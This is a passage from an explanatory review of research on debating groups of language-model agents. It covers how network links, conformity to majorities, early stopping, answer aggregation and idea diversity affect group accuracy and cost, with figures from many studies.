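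Li and colleagues found that both kinds of debate beat a vote. Choi and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments sometimes marked right answers wrong because the software failed to find the final answer in the agent's text. On GSM8K with Qwen, the vote scored 67.0 percent and full debate 75.3 percent under an older extraction method. When Choi and colleagues made the agents write their final answer in a fixed format, the vote scored 94.0 percent and debate 88.7 percent. Li and colleagues also asked for a fixed format, so extraction errors may not explain their result. They also used different models.

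*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared teams of ten small models that debated with teams in which each agent reread and revised only its own answer. Each team had three rounds to answer hard mathematics and science questions. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many *tokens*, the pieces of text that a model processes, and was no more accurate. The study also varied how many of the others each agent read, from two to all nine. Agents conformed strongly to the most common answer even when they read only two others, so going from nine links to two removes most of the token use but perhaps little of the agents' influence on one another.

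### Which links to keep

Networks with the same number of links can differ in what they spread. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave six GPT-3.5 agents different roles and had them answer in sequence, each reading some of the earlier answers. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 questions that the group had got wrong. In both cases they counted how often the group's final answer changed.

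Planted errors and insights both spread further in dense networks. On Shen and colleagues' measure, a chain of agents was up to 19 percent less sensitive to errors than the densest network, while the densest network was 10.5 percent more sensitive to insights than the chain. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the difference in the raw number of changed answers is probably larger. Without planted answers, the group was most accurate at a moderate density. Extra links are less likely to help a group that is usually right, because more of its answers could change from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

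Shen and colleagues recommend giving accurate agents many links and unreliable ones few. A small experiment by Li and colleagues supports this. They put one GPT-3.5 agent and five weaker Mistral agents in a star and asked them which chatbot replies were less harmful. The group agreed with human judgments 67.0 percent of the time with the stronger model in the centre and 65.8 percent with it at the edge. Putting an agent in the centre does not help if it is no better than the rest. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, one of several identical agents combined everyone's answers in each round. After two rounds, this arrangement averaged 65.5 percent with Qwen and 60.9 percent with Llama, well below both the cycle and the complete network.

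Software can also learn which links to keep. AgentPrune gives every possible link a probability, adjusts it based on how well the group answers practice questions, and removes the least useful links. In Shen and colleagues' comparison, networks from AgentPrune and a similar system, AgentDropout, were no better than random networks of moderate density. They then built their own system, EIB-Learner, which learns to design a separate network for each question. They report that it was more accurate than the existing methods on six benchmarks.

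Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?*, also found little benefit from learned links. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini each read two others per round for 14 rounds. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 76.3 percent when the agents formed a cycle, 76.9 percent when each read two randomly chosen agents in every round, and 76.3 percent when they used links learned by a method like AgentPrune's. Repeated runs on a single benchmark typically varied by more than these differences. Agents that read one fixed neighbour and one random peer scored 77.1 percent, and three rules that switched between arrangements during the debate scored 75.7 to 76.5 percent.

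Choosing links for each question might work better if the system can estimate which agents are reliable. Gou and Liu (2026), in *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, had six GPT-3.5 agents debate 300 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each agent read messages from the two others with the highest combined score for past reliability, confidence, relevance and disagreement with the reader, minus a penalty for long messages. On GSM8K, this system was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for a complete network and 80.1 percent for a fixed cycle. The three ranked in the same order on the other two benchmarks. On GSM8K, the system also used less than a third as many tokens as the complete network.

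In these experiments the plain cycle was 1.5 to 2.5 points less accurate than the complete network on every benchmark, whereas Li and colleagues had found the cycle as good or better with the same family of models. Besides changing the links, the trust-based system shortened the messages, weighted the final vote by trust, and based its reliability scores partly on a checker, which could be a program or another model. When Gou and Liu removed the trust weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 81.5 percent, slightly below that of the complete network. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra checking rather than from agents reading less. Gou and Liu warn that an agent that happens to be right early, or merely sounds confident, can gain too much trust and suppress minority views.

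The choice of network may hardly matter for some questions. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models changed their confidence in factual claims and simulated 10,000 agents that behaved the same way. Connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the agents' final beliefs.

### Ending the debate early

A designer can limit influence by ending the debate early as well as by removing links. In a cycle, an agent's answer after r rounds of reading can depend on at most

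2r + 1

of the first answers, because news moves one link per round in each direction. With eight agents, two rounds of reading let five first answers reach any one agent, and four rounds let all eight through. In a complete network a single round is enough for that, but an agent that has read the others once has still had less chance to fall in line than one that has read them ten times.

The copying example in the previous section suggests that accuracy depends more on when the agents stop copying than on how they are linked. When the agents leaned towards the truth, the choice of network changed the vote's accuracy by only 0.6 points after one round, while copying until everyone agreed lowered it by about 4 points.

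Choi and colleagues' results look similar. Between two and five rounds of reading, the complete network's score fell by 3.3 points with Qwen and 1.7 with Llama. Both drops were larger than the gap between the two networks after either two or five rounds.

Wang and colleagues directly tested stopping early by ending the debates with random peers at round 3, after two rounds of reading. The table compares the results with those from the full 14 rounds.

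| Arrangement of eight agents | Average accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle, 14 rounds | 76.3% | 57,300 |
| Random peers, 14 rounds | 76.9% | 57,400 |
| Learned links, 14 rounds | 76.3% | 57,600 |
| Random peers, 3 rounds | 77.3% | 12,400 |

Stopping early used about a fifth of the tokens, in proportion to the number of rounds, with no loss of accuracy. More elaborate rules, which ended the debate only once the most common answer was stable or the agents seemed settled, used more tokens and were no more accurate on average.

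The saving also held on newer models. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Wang and colleagues found that stopping at round 3 raised accuracy from 54.7 to 58.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and from 84.7 to 88.0 percent on ARC-Challenge (school science questions), while using less than a quarter of the tokens on each. GPT-4.1 was an exception on GSM8K, where its accuracy fell from 96.0 to 91.3 percent. Ending a debate early reliably saves tokens, but it can cut off useful corrections for some models and tasks.

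Wang and colleagues' main comparison has no complete network, in which each agent would read all seven others, so it can't show that reading two is better. It also has no vote taken before the agents read each other's answers, so they might have done just as well without any debate, as they often did in Choi and colleagues' tests. The experiment does show that most of the later rounds are unnecessary when each agent reads only two others.

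Choi and colleagues tried a milder limit, in which an agent ignored the others and kept its answer whenever that answer matched the previous round's majority. After two rounds with Qwen, this rule raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points in the complete network and 2 in the cycle, to 76.3 and 75.3 percent, both still slightly below the vote without debate. They also tried a rule that no real system could follow, because it requires knowing the right answer: an agent that gave the right answer never changed it. Accuracy then passed 82 percent in both networks, so without this rule the agents had been finding many right answers and then changing them.

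### Building each answer from a small sample

Most of these experiments treat an answer as something to adopt or reject. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, instead asked a model to combine the useful parts of several solutions. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes a pool of N solutions to a problem independently.
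2. For each place in the next pool, the program draws K solutions at random from the current one.
3. The model reads those K solutions and writes an improved one.
4. The new solutions replace the old pool, and the process repeats.

In one example, the model had to add up the divisors of 9! that end in 1. All four solutions it read ruled out multiples of 5, but only one also ruled out even numbers. The model ruled out both in its new solution, which left ten divisors to check, and reached the right answer, 103.

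Venkatraman and colleagues usually kept a pool of 16 solutions and had the model combine four at a time, so each new solution drew on a quarter of the pool. They compared this with a vote among 160 independent answers and with ten rounds in which the model revised a single solution. With Qwen3-4B, a small model, combining solved 73.2 percent of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, while the vote solved 68.3 percent and revision 53.3 percent. On HMMT 2025, a harder competition, combining solved 47.6 percent, the vote 35.0 percent and revision 39.2 percent. The vote did slightly better than combining on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, with 48.2 percent against 47.4 percent.

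The final answer was picked at random from the last pool, not by vote, so the typical solution must have improved during the process, unlike the typical agent in Choi and colleagues' debates. This may be partly because another copy of the model can check and reuse individual steps of a mathematical solution.

The method takes more computation than the vote. Venkatraman and colleagues gave both the same number of generated solutions, but the model also had to read four others to write each combined solution. With Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, ten steps raised the score on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 from 37.8 to 59.3 percent.

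With the pool fixed at 16 solutions, the model improved most when it read two solutions instead of one, and on most tasks reading more than three added little. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest this may be because the model has trouble using very long inputs. They didn't report results for a model that read most of the pool, so the experiment doesn't show whether a complete network of that size would do worse.

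They also kept K at four and varied the pool size. In a pool of four, every new solution draws on the whole pool, as in a complete network, while in a pool of 16 it draws on a quarter. Results generally improved at first as the pool grew, but a pool of 32 did slightly worse than one of 16 on two tasks. The model also writes more solutions when the pool is larger, so we can't attribute the improvement to sparse reading alone.

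Reading too little can lose a good idea altogether, because each new pool replaces the old one. If just one of 16 solutions is right, the chance that no new solution draws on it is

(1 − K/16)^16

This is about 1 percent if K is four and 12 percent if K is two. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but that solution needs more steps to spread. Venkatraman and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller pool when there is time for only a few steps and the model can't read more solutions at once.

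## What decides whether a group of models settles on the right answer?

Agents' answers can shift a lot within individual debates, which average scores don't show. Some groups start with a correct majority and lose it, while others start wrong and recover. To study these changes, El and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents that exchanged messages for eight rounds. Each group discussed one question with two possible answers, either a competition mathematics problem or a political statement to agree or disagree with. In every round, each agent sent its neighbours its current answer and one supporting reason, then answered again after reading only the newest messages.

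For all four models in the main experiment, wrong majorities on the mathematics problems became correct more often than correct majorities became wrong. On the political statements, three of the four models drifted to the political right, so discussion shifted the groups' positions even where there was no correct answer.

### Do right answers pull harder?

El and colleagues explain these changes with the *Ising model*, which physicists use to describe magnets. Each atom in a magnet points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat randomly knocks some atoms out of line. Here the agents replace the atoms, and the two answers replace up and down. If all links are friendly, a simplified version of the rule gives an agent's chance of answering correctly as

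1 / (1 + e^(−(h + b(2x − 1))))

In this formula, x is the share of right answers among the messages the agent reads, and b is the pull of a unanimous set of messages. h is the agent's own lean, positive if it favours the right answer and negative if it favours the wrong one. An agent with h = 0 and b = 2 answers correctly 73 percent of the time when three quarters of the messages it reads are right.

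El and colleagues then allowed right and wrong messages to have different weights, and right ones had more weight in all four models. By their figures, a friendly neighbour with the right answer had 11 to 17 percent more weight than one with the wrong answer, and they concluded that this difference drives groups towards the truth.

In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) reanalysed 6,400 of the groups and found no such difference. For GPT-4o-mini, a right message had 1.055 times the weight of a wrong one (95 percent confidence interval 0.996 to 1.114). For the other three models, the weights of right and wrong messages were also indistinguishable. The results may disagree because Fukushima's calculation allowed for agents' tendency to stick with their previous answer, while El and colleagues' rule did not.

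If right messages are no more persuasive than wrong ones, the groups' improvement must come from the agents' own lean. Fukushima found a clear lean in the data. An agent that leans towards the right answer will tend to return to it whenever it is asked again, whichever agents are its neighbours.

On easy questions, most agents tend to be right both at the start and at the end, so a plot of starting majorities against outcomes mostly reflects question difficulty. Depending on the model, differences between questions accounted for 50 to 99.5 percent of the variation in how many agents started out right. Among groups that discussed the same question, the share of agents that started out right correlated only weakly with the outcome, between 0.04 and 0.27. An experimenter has to assign the starting answers to measure the effect of a majority by itself.

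In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers without any messages from other agents. Five copies of GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions. Where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Alone, the copies changed 37 percent of their answers, with 727 changes from wrong to right and 452 from right to wrong. Reconsidering alone raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 76.2 to 77.4 percent. Seeing the others' answers and reasoning produced the same accuracy and used 57 percent more tokens.

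Hao and colleagues also compared agents that had kept their answer when asked alone. With equal support from peers, 33 percent of the wrong agents adopted a right answer, while 24 percent of the right agents adopted a wrong one. Right answers may be more persuasive, but an agent that is already right may also have better reasons to keep its answer. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found no reliable difference between how often agents adopted answers from a correctly informed agent and from other peers. Its comparisons included as few as 17 relevant cases, so it could easily have missed a small difference, but if right answers are more persuasive, the effect is modest.

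### Predicting a group from a single agent

We can predict where a group will settle by applying the magnet rule repeatedly. The table shows the results for a large group in which every agent's messages reflect the group as a whole.

| Agents' own lean | Weak pull from messages (b = 1) | Strong pull from messages (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the right answer (62% right alone) | Settles at 72% right from any start | Settles at 99% right if more than 37% start right, otherwise at 4% |
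| Towards the wrong answer (38% right alone) | Settles at 28% right from any start | Settles at 96% right if more than 63% start right, otherwise at 1% |

A group has a tipping point when messages strongly influence its agents, and its starting majority then matters. If that influence is weak, the tipping point disappears and the agents' lean decides the outcome. Reading fewer messages should therefore help a group recover from a wrong starting majority if its members lean toward the right answer.

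Fukushima tested this idea with Llama 3.1 8B and short claims about the climate, most of them false, starting with a single agent. In 31,824 separate queries, the model judged a claim after reading a random mixture of messages for and against it. Its answers fitted a rule like the one above, except that each message counted for less as the number of messages grew. In the two best-fitting formulas, twelve agreeing messages influenced the model only 13 to 25 percent more than three did. This may be why Bertalanič and Fortuna's agents still conformed strongly when they read only two others.

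Fukushima then predicted what groups of 32 such agents would do. Each agent would read a random selection of the other 31, and Fukushima varied the average number read. The measured averages implied that an agent surrounded by wrong answers would still be right about a third of the time after reading one message, but only about 2 percent of the time after reading twelve. Fukushima calculated that if agents read fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 on average, a wrong consensus would be impossible, whatever answers they started with. Fukushima recorded this prediction before running any groups.

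### Why the prediction failed

Fukushima then ran 1,414 debates of eight rounds each, assigning the starting answers at random. The right answer won fewer than half the debates under every combination of number of messages and share of agents starting with that answer. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started with the right answer, the group settled on it in only 28 to 45 percent of debates.

Reading fewer messages helped a little. Among groups that started with few right answers, the share that ended in a wrong consensus fell from 98 to 75 percent as the average number of messages read fell from about ten to between three and four. Fukushima had expected the share to fall below 20 percent. Eight rounds were too few to test the exact threshold of 6.4, because groups near a threshold move slowly. But at the lowest reading level, the theory predicted almost no wrong consensus within eight rounds,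 so the short debates can't explain why the prediction failed there.

The error was in the agents' lean. On the claims Fukushima used for the measurements, an average agent that had read no messages was right about 72 percent of the time. On the four claims used in the debates, it was right only 54 to 63 percent of the time. These four claims were false, and the model gave more weight to messages that affirmed a claim than to messages that denied it, so messages pushed the agents toward the wrong answer. By Fukushima's figures, an agent that read six messages on each side would have been right only 31 to 40 percent of the time.

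When Fukushima put each claim's own lean into the theory and left the message weights unchanged, the theory reproduced the results well. For three of the four claims, it predicted a wrong consensus from every starting point at every reading level tested. The debates had failed because of how the model responded to these particular claims, and limiting the messages couldn't make up for that.

A further experiment showed that the wording was responsible. Fukushima reversed the four false claims so that affirming them was correct. The groups, which had mostly affirmed the originals, affirmed the rewrites too. By the end of the debates, 98 to 100 percent of agents were right about the rewrites, compared with 0 to 43 percent for the originals. On three other claims that were true, most agents ended up right even when only one in eight had started right, so a test with only true claims would have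 made this model seem excellent at finding the truth.

Qwen3 8B, by contrast, did not always favour affirming a claim, and many of its groups had a tipping point. Fukushima's method, which uses measurements of single agents, correctly predicted the type of outcome in 15 of 16 conditions in the larger of two tests. Where there was a tipping point, the predicted starting share was off by 4 percentage points on average. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear preference for affirming messages, although the estimate was imprecise and Fukushima ran no debates with it. The wording effect may therefore be mainly a weakness of some small models, but larger models can have other biases.

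### How links affect the speed of agreement

The *DeGroot model* is a weighted version of the process mentioned earlier, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' views. The group ends up at a weighted average of its starting opinions, with more weight on central members. The speed depends on a number λ between 0 and 1, calculated from the network and the weights, which is generally lower when there are more links. Disagreement halves every

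ln 2 / (−ln λ)

rounds. This is about 6.6 rounds if λ is 0.9 and one round if it is 0.5.

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested both predictions with 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds, and another model scored their opinions. The formula closely predicted how quickly the agents would agree. The prediction of their final opinions was no better than chance, correctly identifying whether they were for, neutral or against in 32 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

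The groups moved towards opinions that the model already favoured. Groups that started strongly in favour of Bitcoin could turn against it, while those that started against it stayed against it. On veganism, groups drifted towards support instead. Groups with more links settled sooner, but the topic influenced which opinion they settled on much more than the number of links did.

A small bias is enough to make a group confident in a false claim if it acts in every round. Dhayalkar points out that if each round raises the average confidence in a false claim by one percentage point, a group that starts at 30 percent will approach certainty after 70 rounds. In his simulations, the network hardly mattered, and groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. However, the simulated agents followed measured averages and did not write messages to each other.

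The pattern of links between models sometimes changes which answer a group agrees on. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated up to 100,000 agents whose choices were based on measurements of four models. Pairs of linked agents each picked one of two words and scored points if they matched. The sparsest networks took up to twelve times as long to agree as a complete network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won in every network. One exception was GPT-4o's choice between "tall" and "short". "Tall" won almost every time in the complete network, while "short" won at least 94.5 percent of the time when each agent had four links. Neither word was correct, so the study did not test whether sparse groups are more accurate.

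### How readily agents follow a majority

How much other models' answers sway a model has been easier to measure than the outcome of whole debates. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) first had 23 models answer questions alone, then told each model that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often a model gave up its own right answer for the wrong one, on general knowledge (MMLU), hard science (GPQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA).

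| What the model reads | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority with one right dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong peers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

When a model reads one wrong peer instead of four, the damage falls by half on general knowledge but by only a third on hard science. Models yielded to wrong peers most on the subjects they knew least about. It is especially easy to talk a model out of a date or number that it can't work out.

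Protecting models against wrong peers also tends to make them less open to correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo tested five instructions meant to help models resist pressure, such as asking them to reflect before committing to an answer. The most effective one from earlier research raised the share of right answers that models kept on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points, but lowered the share of corrections they accepted by 15.3 points.

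Studies disagree about whether larger models conform less. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model faced seven peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 7.1 percent of the time when no peer supported the right one, and 0.2 percent when five did. Models with up to 4 billion parameters followed it 27.8 percent of the time when no peer supported the right answer and 25.2 percent when two did. These smaller models mostly abandoned the wrong answer only once four of the seven peers were right. Hussain and Nielbo, whose models had 14 to 70 billion total parameters, found no relation between size and conformity. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9 percent of the time against a majority of six and 32.6 percent against a majority of three. The studies' prompts and questions differ too much to compare their rates directly.

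Much of this "conformity" may depend little on other agents. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) showed six small models a bare statement of a wrong answer six times, without attributing it to anyone. The models gave up 66.5 percent of their right answers, compared with 10.3 percent when they were only asked to check their work. Attributing the six statements to experts raised the figure to 79.4 percent, but attributing them to unnamed people lowered it to 57.4 percent. A model this sensitive to repeated text will be misled by six copies of one mistake even if it has no tendency to defer to a majority.

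Cutting links between models may not preserve disagreement. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven different models judge whether pieces of code were correct. After one round of reading each other's verdicts and reasons, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. About 80 percent of this rise in agreement also occurred when the judges reconsidered without seeing any peers' responses. Because some judges' replies were unusable, Shu could follow only 291 of the 600 pieces of code through every round, and these were easier than average. Even so, the result suggests that agents can converge by making the same revisions separately, which removing every link wouldn't prevent.

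### Whose answers carry weight

Giving some agents more influence than others can affect accuracy more than changing the number of links. *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?* compared groups where the most influential agents were the most competent with groups where they were the least competent. The table shows how much accuracy changed during the discussion, in percentage points.

| Task | Competent agents have most influence | Less competent agents have most influence |
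|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.5 | −2.8 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +5.0 | −5.4 |
| Hard science (GPQA) | +0.1 | −0.8 |
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | +3.9 | −1.8 |

Influence was about equally concentrated in both kinds of group. Rings and other sparse networks changed accuracy only moderately. The agents weighed strong evidence about the same whoever presented it, but gave weak or wrong evidence more weight when it came from a high-status agent. Status therefore did the most harm when that agent was wrong.

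The same principle applies when agents hold different documents. Jain, Krishnamurthy and Zhang (2025), in *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs*, ran networks of 100 models and found that more of them ended up with the truth when the influential ones had the correct information. A group is also easiest to attack from its influential positions. In the most unequal of Passaro and colleagues' networks, agents that stubbornly promoted the losing word could overturn an established agreement with 3 percent of the group if they held the best-connected positions, but needed 35 percent if they held the least connected ones.

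A designer can use these results only if they can find out which agents are competent on the question at hand. On the hard science tasks, where help would be most useful, giving competent agents more influence made almost no difference. The benefit on the other tasks doesn't show that the agents recognised good arguments, because the experimenters had given the better agents more influence.

### When reading less can help

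If a group's members would usually find the right answer by themselves, reading fewer messages protects the group when many of them happen to start with the wrong one. Fukushima's experiments with Qwen3 8B include a small example. On one claim, about 19 percent of agents had to start with the right answer for the group to succeed. That share fell to about 17 percent when agents read fewer messages, and below the lowest share tested when they read fewer still.

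If the agents lean towards the wrong answer, reading less of each other's messages can make the group do worse, because only those messages sustain the right answer. In the lower row of the table for the magnet rule, a group with a strong pull can keep a correct majority of more than 63 percent. With a weak pull, it loses even that majority, because each agent returns to its own mistake.

Fukushima advises designers to test an agent's lean on a question before deciding how many messages it reads ("measure the threshold first, then set the budget"). They have to measure the lean on the actual question, because it didn't carry over even between claims on the same subject. If nobody knows the answer to a yes-or-no question yet, a designer can still ask the agent about both the claim and its opposite, and an agent that affirms both is responding to the wording.

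To correct itself, a group leaning toward a wrong answer needs information that the agents' first impressions lacked. Hussain and Nielbo found that models could get some of it by working through a question step by step before answering. On the MMLU subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer, this helped them keep 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. On hard science and obscure facts, where the models could not check their reasoning as well, resisting wrong peers again meant rejecting more right ones.

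## Does limiting communication help models that must explore?

Agents that run experiments or search for better solutions may learn from their next attempt that the group was wrong, while debaters lack this source of correction. Studies of such agents come closer to the scientific case, but most measure how good a solution the group finds or how varied its ideas are, not whether it picks the right answer.

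### Sixteen agents on a map

He and colleagues gave language models the task that Mason and Watts had given people. Sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, searched a 101-by-101 grid in which each point had a hidden payoff between 0 and 100. The study kept Mason and Watts's rules and eight networks, so every agent saw the results of three neighbours and only path length varied. Each type of agent played 480 games, on maps of three difficulty levels.

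In the standard setup, the network made no clear difference. Each extra step in average path length lowered the average payoff by 0.41 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.62). The agents' first guesses explain at least part of this. The instructions didn't say where to begin, and 7,677 of the 7,680 first guesses were the exact centre of the map, so sixteen agents together usually learned the payoff of only one point from their first guesses.

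He and colleagues then added one sentence to the first round's instructions, telling each agent to choose its first point at random. The average payoff rose by 9.4 points, more than three times the whole range of the network effect. Path length now also affected the payoff, which fell by 1.37 points with each extra step (p = 0.003).

When agents start at random points, one of them has often found a good area that most of the others can't yet see, and short paths through the network let the others learn about it sooner. On the hardest maps, about 5 percent of points scored 80 or more. Sixteen random guesses include at least one such point 56 percent of the time, but the four guesses that any one agent knows about include one only 19 percent of the time. When all the agents start at the centre, they have the same information and so have nothing to share at first.

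The table compares the models with people and with two statistical programs, which estimate the payoffs of untried points from the results they have read. A choice counts as copying if it lies within three grid units of a neighbour's previous choice.

| | Models, standard start | Models, random start | Statistical programs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in payoff per extra step of path length | −0.41 | −1.37 | −0.99 and −1.26 | −4.65 |
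| Choices that copied a neighbour | 77% | 86% | 74% and 75% | 54% |
| Correlation between an individual's copying and payoff | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Games in which the group found a payoff of at least 99 | 25–54% | 62–76% | 91–99% | |

People searched different maps, so only the direction of the network effect can be compared between people and models. The models copied more often than people did, but their copying was less closely related to how well they did. They also bunched together more tightly, and by the last round the average distance between two agents had fallen to two or three grid units, compared with about ten for people.

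In the final round, the network had no detectable effect on the payoffs of any of the artificial agents. Short paths did help groups improve sooner, which fits the part of Zollman's result about speed. But groups with long paths did not end up ahead, as the other part would suggest, even on the maps with the most local peaks. Every agent had three neighbours, so the experiment can't show what would happen if each read one other agent or all fifteen.

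### A swarm that agrees too soon

Zomer and De Domenico (2026), in *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, compared how groups of language models and *particle swarm optimisation* search for the best value of a mathematical function. Particle swarm optimisation is an older method in which "particles" move through the possible inputs by a fixed rule that draws them towards the best points they and their neighbours have found.

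Individual models made better decisions than individual particles. In groups, however, they tended to agree and to exploit patterns, which made them prone to converging too early. Changing the network reduced this problem, but the swarm of models then typically converged more slowly than the particles. De Domenico, who writes the blog *Complexity Thoughts*, adds that cooperating models found the best solution more reliably than isolated ones only when their communication preserved enough diversity.

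This result is close to the ranking that Zollman's mechanism predicts, in which limited communication does better than both no communication and full sharing. But the mechanism is probably Lazer and Friedman's, because a mathematical function normally gives the same value every time, so a good solution can't look bad by chance.

The results from He and colleagues don't contradict this. Even their fastest network was sparse, so they may not have tested the dense communication that causes the harm.

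### A bandit game without bad luck

*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) uses a bandit game, which looks much more like Zollman's model. Ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B played for twenty rounds. In each round, an agent could take a safe reward of 10 or pay 8 to try an unknown option. The unknown option always paid 24, a net gain of 16, but the agents didn't know this at the start.

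Ilami and Heydari varied the number of one-way links from 0 to the maximum of 90. Each link let one agent see another's past choices. The researchers added up all the agents' rewards, counting each round 5 percent less than the one before. The total rose from 1,823 with no links to 2,031 with all of them. A group that always took the safe reward would get 1,283, and one that always took the better option would get 2,053. Adding all the links raised the group's share of the possible gain over the safe reward from about 70 to 97 percent. Rearranging 40 links changed the total by less than 2 percent.

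Full communication clearly performed best in this game, but Zollman's problem could not have arisen in it. One trial reveals the option's true value, so no agent can abandon it after an unlucky result. All ten agents also learned the best reward found so far, so the links gave them no extra evidence about the option. The links only showed agents what others were choosing, which presumably encouraged hesitant agents to follow.

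Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. In another of the games, each agent gained by keeping its tokens, although the group gained when everyone contributed. The total fell from 9,299 when no agents were linked to 5,514 when all were, because agents mainly copied one another's low contributions. Zollman noted that exploration can pose a similar dilemma, because the explorer makes the sacrifice and everyone shares the benefit. In the bandit game, exploring stopped being a sacrifice as soon as one agent had tried the unknown option. If it had remained a sacrifice, seeing more of the other agents might have spread caution instead of exploration.

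### Ideas that become alike

Before a research group can test rival hypotheses, someone has to think of them. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied this stage with more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics, most of them written by groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents. They measured variety with the *Vendi score*, which estimates how many distinct ideas a set contains:

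V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals, and they add up to 1. For two proposals with similarity s, they are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The pair counts as two ideas if s is 0, as one if s is 1, and as about 1.4 if s is 0.8. Five doctoral students judged which sets of proposals were more varied, without knowing which kind of group had written them. Their majority judgment matched the score in 87 percent of cases.

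Larger groups added little variety. As groups grew from three agents to seven, the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

Chen and colleagues also compared an ordinary group discussion with two ways of limiting contact. In the first, agents wrote down their ideas before reading anyone else's, and these groups started with the most varied ideas. In the second, the program divided the agents into random subgroups each round, and agents read only what their own subgroup had written. Ideas in these groups became more varied again midway through the discussion, and in the later turns their members criticised one another more than members of the other groups did.

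The benefit of subgroups may depend on the model. With o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, subgroups reduced variety, although the agents' roles also changed in that comparison. The three arrangements ranked in the same order with GPT-5.1 as with DeepSeek-V3, but GPT-5.1's ideas stayed within a narrow range throughout.

More variety also didn't mean higher ratings. Groups playing early-career researchers had a Vendi score of 8.1 and an average quality rating of 7.9 out of 10, while groups playing experts from different fields had 4.6 and 8.5. DeepSeek-V3 rated its own proposals, and nobody carried out the proposed research, so we don't know whether the more varied sets contained better hypotheses or just more kinds of weak ones. *The Cost of Coordination* gives a reason for caution, since it found that pairs of GPT-4o agents explored more than single agents but discovered less on situation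 puzzles, in which a solver has to work out the story behind a strange scene.

Cutting links can't preserve variety that each model would lose by itself. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or a goal. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote stayed close to where it had begun. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length ranged more widely. When a single model read only its own earlier output, its writing also moved away from its starting point at first, but then that movement slowed. This kind of narrowing can therefore happen without agents reading each other's output.

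Kong and colleagues tried thirteen remedies, including changes to the agents' memory, instructions and number, and none reliably broadened the conversation. Making the models' word choice extremely random produced many more different words but less variety of meaning. Adding outside material every 30 rounds didn't help either. But that material only disturbed the conversation, and the agents never learned whether anything they had written was true or useful. Agents that get such feedback by testing their ideas might behave differently.

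### Separate populations of programs

*Evolutionary program search*, the approach behind Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, provides such tests. A language model edits an existing program or combines several. Software then runs and scores the new program, and the better programs become the starting points for further edits.

Many of these systems divide the programs into *islands*, populations that evolve separately (*EvoMaestro*, 2026). In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the islands periodically exchange their best programs along a fixed network. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) separates the islands more loosely, putting a permanent agent in charge of each one that can read any program from any other island and decide whether to use it.

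Islands protect ideas that need time to develop. Suppose one program scores 80 and has little room for improvement, while another scores 60 but would reach 95 after ten more edits. In a single population, a system that mostly edits the highest scorers may never edit the second program. On a separate island, the second program competes only with its own relatives. Later exchange between islands also matters, because the rest of the population can't build on the improved program until it leaves its island. The students in Derex and Boyd's experiment had the same two advantages, because they worked in pairs and sometimes swapped partners.

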